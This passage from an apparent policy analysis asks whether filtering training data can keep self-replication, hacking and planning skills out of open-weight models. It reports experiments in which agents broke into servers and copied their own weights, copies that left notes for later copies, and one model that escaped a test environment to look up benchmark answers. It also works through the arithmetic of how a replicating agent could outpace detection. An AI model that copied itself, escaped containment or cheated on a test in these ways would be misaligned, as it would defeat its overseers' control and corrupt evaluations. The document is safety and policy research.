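| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% |

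All three Claude models almost always broke in. The rise from 6% to 81% came from improvements in moving the files and starting the copy, which are everyday tasks for a system administrator. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a filter aimed at hacking would miss the abilities that improve most.

However, the first column would look very different on a real network. Each server had one simple flaw and no additional defences, and its login details were stored where the agent could find them. The researchers also gave the agents the server's address. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips.

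Copies could make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In the more systematic tests, copies of the largest Qwen model succeeded against their next targets only 6% to 9% of the time.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a small model could spread without large servers. They found that open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could complete the whole process. It reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan,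 2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, told them to spread and given them access to machines with no login. Nolan quotes him as saying that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. His criticism is fair with respect to breaking into machines. But the experiment did test whether an agent could set up a working copy once it had access, and a hacking filter would not remove that skill.

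### Which steps depend on recognisable text?

A good target for a filter is concentrated, recognisable, separable and not derivable. None of the four steps clearly meets all four conditions.

An agent can obtain a computer by renting one or by breaking into one. Renting mostly means opening an account, paying and following the provider's instructions. Ordinary help pages explain this, and a developer would have no good reason to remove them. The ability to earn the money is just as hard to isolate, because an agent might earn it through any paid work it can do online. Using deception to pass an identity check is a more specialised skill, and a classifier could probably find much of the text about it.

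Breaking into computers is the best candidate for filtering, because security researchers write about it in a distinctive vocabulary. But Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that this skill would be hard to separate from programming.

Obtaining the weights may be the hardest step in replicating a closed model, since the developer keeps them on guarded servers. Publishing the weights removes that obstacle. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent worked out for itself that the model was available on a public website and downloaded it from there instead of copying it from the first machine. An open-weight model therefore needs fewer steps to replicate itself than a closed one, and filtering its pretraining data cannot restore the obstacle that publication removed.

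Starting the copy takes specific know-how, such as which program loads the weights and which settings it needs. Text about this is easy to recognise, and filtering it out probably wouldn't make a model much worse at other things. But an agent without this know-how can usually work it out. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that didn't know how to start its own model. It guessed, read the error messages and searched the computer's files until it found the answer. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with only 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

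The 2025 study also suggests that self-replication depends on general competence. Of 32 agents, each with a different language model, 11 replicated at least once in ten trials. Only models above a certain average score on a general benchmark succeeded, and success was most closely related to reasoning, language and following instructions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a generally better model usually also knows more about running AI software.

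Keeping the copy running is largely routine administration too. People who run websites need tools that restart programs after a crash, and an agent can use them too. Staying hidden is less routine, and text about it should be easier to recognise. But defenders write much of that text because they need to know what to look for, so removing it would make a model worse at protecting networks.

A developer could also remove text that is explicitly about AI systems copying themselves. One critic of the 2024 study relayed the researchers' suggestion that this might reduce the risk, but doubted that it would stop a more capable model from learning how to replicate as it went along. The same critic noted that a user can ask an agent to copy files to another computer and start a program there without mentioning replication. A model that couldn't do this would be of little use to anyone who works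 with servers.

### The case for removing one link

The strongest argument for filtering is that a chain fails if any necessary link is missing. A developer wouldn't have to remove planning, programming and administration, all of which have great value, but only the one ability that is easiest to separate from the rest. Suppose that $p_i$ is the chance that an agent completes step $i$ after completing the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all $n$ steps is

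$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

For the largest Qwen model, Air and colleagues' results give the chances of taking control of the server, handing over to a second agent that does the copying, finding the model's files and moving them:

$$0.64 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$$

Every run that got this far ended with a working copy. If a filter had lowered the first number to zero, the result would have been zero no matter how good the model was at everything else.

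There is a little evidence that one gap in an agent's knowledge can be enough to prevent self-replication. In three of the ten Llama trials in 2024, the agent didn't know how to replicate. In one case, it didn't realise that a copy needs its own running language model, so it started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model. But in other trials, agents that began without the necessary knowledge learned it by exploring their own files.

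Reducing a link to nearly zero may not be enough, because a replicating agent can keep trying. If each copy makes $m$ attempts before somebody shuts it down, it produces $mP$ further copies on average, and the number of copies grows as long as

$$mP > 1$$

Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts before being detected. If a filter cut the success rate from 19% to 1.9%, each copy would still make four or five more in that time. The filter would have to push the rate below about 0.4% to stop the growth.

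This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways, because an agent would soon run out of suitable machines, and one that lacks a skill might fail every time for the same reason. But it does show that a filter has to do much more than make the agent unreliable, since a replicating agent needs only an occasional success. Filtering out data on long-horizon planning could still be useful if it made an agent fail more often.

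### Ways around a missing link

The argument also assumes that the missing ability is necessary, and an agent often has more than one way to complete a step. If it has several independent methods, with chances of success $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_k$, its chance of completing the step is

$$p = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_k)$$

so a filter has to remove all of them to bring $p$ to zero. An agent that can't break into a computer might still be able to rent one. The agents in the 2026 experiments also chose several different ways to move the weights, although nobody had told them which to use.

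Filtering out hacking skills can still help if it forces an agent to rent computers instead of taking over other people's. Renting takes money, and the cloud provider has a record of the account and can close it. An agent that can only rent therefore seems easier to find and stop, and it probably spreads more slowly. This may be the best practical reason to filter out hacking, even if filtering doesn't prevent replication.

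A model can also make up for missing knowledge by reading documentation. Filtered biology models could use a fact once someone had put the right passage in the prompt, and software is unusually well suited to this because it often comes with its own instructions. Error messages show the agent what went wrong, and it can test a correction within seconds, whereas a virologist who follows a poor protocol may wait days to see it fail.

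Looking things up helps an agent less with breaking into other systems. Public reports describe many known security flaws, but the agent still has to work out which ones apply to an unfamiliar system and exploit them. That takes skill as well as information, so a filtered agent might be much worse at breaking in than at starting a copy. None of the replication experiments used a filtered model, so this is a guess.

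Self-replication excludes human help by definition, but a person can help before it begins. Someone who wants a model to spread could give it a cloud account, a machine to start from, or a program that does the step the model can't. Air and colleagues take this kind of deliberate release seriously because criminals and states already use self-spreading software. Such a person could also fine-tune the model on the material that was filtered out.

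A filtered model would need this help only once, because if one copy discovers how to do a step, or a person writes it down, every later copy can read the instructions. A filter could keep the knowledge out of the weights, but the copies could still carry it in files. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for their later copies, and success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, Nolan reports.

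Filtering therefore protects better against an agent that starts copying itself unaided than against a person who wants it to. By late 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, although other researchers have prompted such behaviour with contrived scenarios. An open-weight release carries both risks, because a developer can't assume that the people who download the model won't try to make it copy itself.

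### Filtering out programming altogether

When O'Brien announced the biology study online in 2025, a reader suggested removing all data about programming and hacking from attempts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The reader thought a superintelligent system would escape anyway, but the filter might give people more time to stop a less capable one. They also doubted anyone would adopt the idea, because writing code is one of the main commercial reasons to build these systems.

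Filtering out code has some advantages over filtering out only hacking. Code is easy to recognise, and an agent needs some programming or administration skill for nearly every step. With no programming ability, it would struggle to adapt when a standard command failed, whether it had rented the computer or broken into it. An attacker could easily find code to train it on, but teaching a model to program from scratch should take far more fine-tuning than teaching it a few facts about one attack.

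The reader was probably right about adoption, though. Models seem to learn step-by-step reasoning partly from code, according to Ruis and colleagues, so removing it could weaken them well beyond software. Some companies' safety policies also give replication less weight than they once did. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether it releases a model, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards.

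A programming filter makes more sense for specialised models, such as translation systems or reading tutors, which don't need to configure servers. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, Sarah Edwards, a British MP, asked why developers had to train models on everything, and suggested that models for specific public-sector tasks would be easier to contain. This could work when buyers know in advance what they will use a model for, but most people who download a general-purpose model don't.

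O'Brien replied that he was more interested in a narrower filter, and wanted to know how well developers could remove offensive security knowledge without harming a model's other software engineering skills. Many proposals for controlling untrusted AI systems rely on computer security, so a model that knew less about defeating it should be easier to contain. He expected the two to be hard to separate, but said he had thought the same about biology.

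### How to test whether hacking is separable

Moonshot's result gives some reason to doubt that O'Brien's filter would work, but the company filtered only later training. A proper test would train several models from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of text, on different data:

- One model would learn from everything.
- Another would learn from data without security material, at every stage from pretraining to the tasks used in reinforcement learning.
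- A control model would lose an equal amount of ordinary code and technical writing.
- A fourth would learn from data without any programming, to show how much ability remains when the filter is as broad as possible.

Models with about 30 billion weights would probably be large enough. Qin and colleagues trained a model of that size that could solve some real software problems, and a Qwen model with 27 billion weights completed the replication chain in a third of its runs. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they might fail at hacking even with unfiltered data.

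The researchers would then give every model the same practice on ordinary programming tasks and test it at several points. They would measure how well it does general software engineering, finds and repairs flaws, and exploits flaws in isolated test systems. They would also test each step of replication before trying the whole chain, with renting available in some trials and not in others. This would show whether losing one ability stops an agent or only changes its method.

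For usefulness, the most important comparison is between the security-filtered model and the control model. If the filtered model is no worse at engineering, any loss in engineering ability comes from having less technical text, not from missing security material in particular. For safety, the important result is how hacking ability changes as general programming improves. If it stays close to zero, the two skills are separable. If it rises steadily, the model is learning to hack from ordinary programming, and filtering security text will only delay this.

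Researchers could begin with GRAM, by deleting a model's cybersecurity module and testing whether the model can still find and repair simple flaws. They would need to repeat the tests with documentation available, and again after fine-tuning on increasing amounts of security material, because a separable skill may still be easy to restore.

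## Does withholding last if other developers do not filter?

A filter withholds little if people can download another model that has the missing skill. How long the withholding lasts therefore depends on what other developers release and on how hard the filtered model is to retrain. Open-weight developers could all filter out hazardous biology without losing much, but filtering out long-horizon planning would remove much of what they sell. A developer who did that alone would probably lose customers without keeping the skill from anyone for long.

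### Downloading a different model

Suppose a developer publishes a filtered model at time $T_0$. Let $T_{\text{rival}}$ be the time when someone else publishes an equally capable model that has the missing skill, and $T_{\text{restore}}$ the time when someone fine-tunes the skill back into the filtered model and shares the result. The filter delays the skill by

$$\text{delay} = \max\big(0,\; \min(T_{\text{rival}},\, T_{\text{restore}}) - T_0\big)$$

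Fine-tuning experiments measure only how hard it is to restore a withheld skill to a filtered model. Even if restoring it took ten years, filtering would not delay anyone who could already use a rival model with that skill.

This may have happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that the filtered release scored slightly lower on Moonshot's own hacking test than V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek. Anyone who wanted an open model for hacking could therefore have used V4.1-Flash instead. By this measure, the filter withheld at most the 4.8 points by which Moonshot's unfiltered build outscored DeepSeek's model, which is one task if the test had 21.

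Hazardous biology has the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, did far better on the biology questions than O'Brien's filtered models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading open-weight developers. Six of the developers mentioned selecting data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a whole section, and some of those passages were about training after pretraining. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 didn't mention selecting data for safety. Developers may filter without reporting it, but someone looking for an unfiltered model probably has several to choose from.

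Old unfiltered models also stay in circulation, so new filters can at most keep a skill out of the most capable models. Even that may not help much, because an agent can query other models. A filtered model that plans well could query an older, unfiltered one about virology, and the older model would only need to supply the answer. If planning were the missing skill, the user could have an unfiltered model do the planning and call the filtered model for specialised work. None of the filtering experiments tested such a pair.

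A rival's model can also supply training data through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anyone who holds an unfiltered open model can generate as much text on the missing subject as they can afford, which weakens the argument that attackers will run short of good data. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the methods that are known to weaken a model's safeguards but have not yet been tried against tamper-resistant training.

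Distillation passes on only what appears in the first model's outputs, so it can also leave a skill out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation among the ways to limit a model's harmful abilities. The Decoder suggested that it may explain why the original Kimi K3 was weak at developing exploits. In tests by the British and American governments, the leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 achieved none. A model that learned programming from closed models that refuse to write exploits could well have such a gap. If distillation was the cause, the effect was brief, since K3.1 Pro solved most of the exploit tasks on Moonshot's own test about three months later, after much more reinforcement learning.

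### What each filter costs the developer

O'Brien's filters barely changed general test scores, so most customers would never notice that a model lacked detailed knowledge of virology. Biologists might notice, but a developer could offer them a separate hosted model.

Long tasks are a large part of what developers now advertise. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot promotes K3.1 Pro for coding, financial research and other agentic work. It reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long-horizon coding, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. The blog also describes how the model spent 167 "missions" improving a simulated human, which at first collapsed within seconds and eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot AI's model card for the earlier model, *Kimi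 K3*, also compares it with competitors on agent tests.

These figures are Moonshot's own, and they reflect what it expects to sell. They don't measure how much customers use agents for long projects. They do show that the competition is close, since a planning filter that lowered K3.1 Pro's Terminal-Bench score by 8 points would have put it behind GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models also compete on price. According to Fortune (2026), K3 appeared just as businesses were increasingly questioning the price of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A business might switch to a cheaper model that is nearly as good, but probably not to one that loses track of a job halfway through.

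Moonshot's own choice fits this pattern, since it kept the general coding tasks even though it thought they helped the model to hack.

Customers pay for some of the same skills that make a model dangerous. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found K3 substantially more reliable over long hacking sessions than the open-weight models the company had tested before. K3 was better at keeping track of an attack and recovering when an approach failed. A developer would want the same abilities in a model that fixes software.

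If every developer of open models filtered out planning data, none would lose customers to the others. But each would gain by being the first to stop, and developers of closed models would go on selling capable agents. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives even to research robust safeguards for open models. Companies seem unlikely to filter out planning data without a rule that also binds their competitors.

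### Moonshot's release policy

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and it argues that hacking ability should spread gradually.

This policy delays a capability but doesn't withhold it permanently. Let $F(t)$ be the hacking ability of the best closed model at time $t$, and let $d$ be the delay that the developer thinks is long enough. The most capable open model it would release at time $t$ has ability

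$$O(t) = F(t-d)$$

so whatever closed models can do today, an open model may do after a further time $d$. The limit rises as fast as closed models improve. Moonshot's open models became much better at hacking in about three months, and by the company's account this was within the policy.

A similar policy for planning would withhold very little. Leading models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so a model three months behind could still handle tasks $2^{-3/3.6} \approx 0.56$ times as long as the leading models can.

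The policy also treats open and closed models as comparable, although the same hacking ability is more dangerous in weights that nobody can monitor or withdraw. A series of releases can also greatly increase the total risk even if each adds an acceptable amount, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

### Safety work or marketing?

Moonshot had reasons to want good publicity. Constantin reports that the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. O'Brien wrote that one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", or presenting something as a safety measure when it does little for safety. He thought the filter's effect on Moonshot's private test was weak, and the headlines left that out. Casper and colleagues also warn researchers to watch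 for safetywashing, though their warning isn't specifically about Moonshot.

One of O'Brien's readers expected Moonshot to publish weights for a weaker model than the one it was demonstrating, and called this "openwashing". AISI later found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, which counts against the reader's prediction if AISI tested the model that people can download.

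Maier is more sympathetic. He points out that Moonshot published a comparison that made its own filter look modest, which developers rarely do, and suggests asking other developers for the same figures. That seems right because, although the filter gave little protection, the scores are some of the only evidence from a leading model about how much hacking skill remains when the security data is removed. Moonshot could have announced the filter without publishing them.

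### What an outsider could check

An outsider could in principle check the training data, the filter or the finished model. Checking the data is the most direct but the hardest, because even if a developer publishes its collection, nobody can tell from the files that the model learned from them and nothing else. Cryptographic "proof of training" could address this by letting a developer prove that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say that the computation needed is currently prohibitive for runs with trillions of pieces of data, and that the method would at best suit niche uses. It also works best for simple facts about training, such as whether the data included any virology papers from a given list. It is less suited to showing that the data included nothing that teaches planning, because someone first has to decide which documents teach it.

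Checking the filter is easier, because an auditor who has the blocklist or classifier could run it on sample documents and count what it misses. A developer might not want to publish a tool that also helps people find the dangerous material, but could show it to a regulator in confidence.

Anyone can test a model once its weights are public. A low score alone doesn't show that the developer filtered the training data, since the knowledge may be hidden rather than absent. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can help distinguish the two cases. In the biology study, it brought back hidden knowledge but not knowledge that had been filtered out.

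Outsiders can't measure how much the filter changed the model without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot hasn't published. A government institute could test both versions privately. Developers could also report how the filtered model responds to fine-tuning. In Casper and colleagues' survey, only OpenAI had published such a test, for gpt-oss.

### What current rules and guidance ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, does not require developers to filter their training data. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to safety measures that suit the way they release the model and are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks. The chapter lists filtering as the first of eight examples of such measures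 and leaves the choice to developers. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* could give the impression that filtering is compulsory, because it includes filtering among the measures that developers must build in.

The chapter's only example of filtering is removing data that might give a model undesirable propensities, such as reasoning that misrepresents how it reached an answer. The evidence for filtering is much better for knowledge than for propensities. The chapter also lists two agentic capabilities, long-horizon planning and self-replication, among the possible sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider both, but it includes no instruction to withhold either.

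Before releasing a model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report describing every safety measure, how it meets the standard and what its limitations are. This gives the regulator more than the public usually gets, though signatories need only describe the training data at a high level. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, which leaves out many developers whose models people could use instead.

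Under another provision of the code, signatories don't have to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available to download. This makes sense for a single model, but combined with a policy like Moonshot's, it could weaken protections on both sides. Open developers could release more because closed models are ahead, and closed developers could then guard their older models less because open ones have caught up.

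The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with no legal force, says developers of open-weight models should evaluate the risks before releasing them, with additional testing because people can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. It suggests judging a release partly by how much risk it adds to that from existing models, but acknowledges that this is hard to estimate. Casper and colleagues ask developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences, but recommends using it alongside others, partly because researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities.

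In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules covered general-purpose models with those abilities, they could affect several leading open-weight developers at once, which one company's filter can't do.

### Buying time for defences

A filter that only delays a capability can still be worth having if somebody gets a defence ready before the delay ends. A few extra months might let software companies repair flaws that closed models have already found, or let more DNA suppliers start screening orders for dangerous sequences.

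The time available is short, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts leading open models only several months behind closed ones, and Casper and colleagues say 6 to 12 months. That gap exists even without filtering, so a filter adds time only if it holds back the open model that would otherwise have been first to gain the capability. Progress can also be abrupt. Irregular reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, one of its hacking tests. By the following summer, Irregular was describing how quickly open models were following closed ones.

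Defenders also need access to the capability before attackers get it. Moonshot argues that open models help people secure old software that nobody else examines, and a delay holds those people back too. Closed models can meet some of this need if defenders can afford them and are allowed to use them for security work.

Even then, the defences may not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence of how well most protective measures work against AI-related harms, and describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Whether a delay is long enough also depends on the threat, because repairing a known flaw may take days, while building a vaccine stockpile can take years.

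It is less clear how anyone would use the extra time before capable planners become freely available. The EU code mentions ways to identify AI agents, specialised protocols for agents to communicate and tools for monitoring incidents. These might help cloud providers and banks notice an agent acting without permission, but only if these firms adopt them before the filtered skill becomes available anyway.
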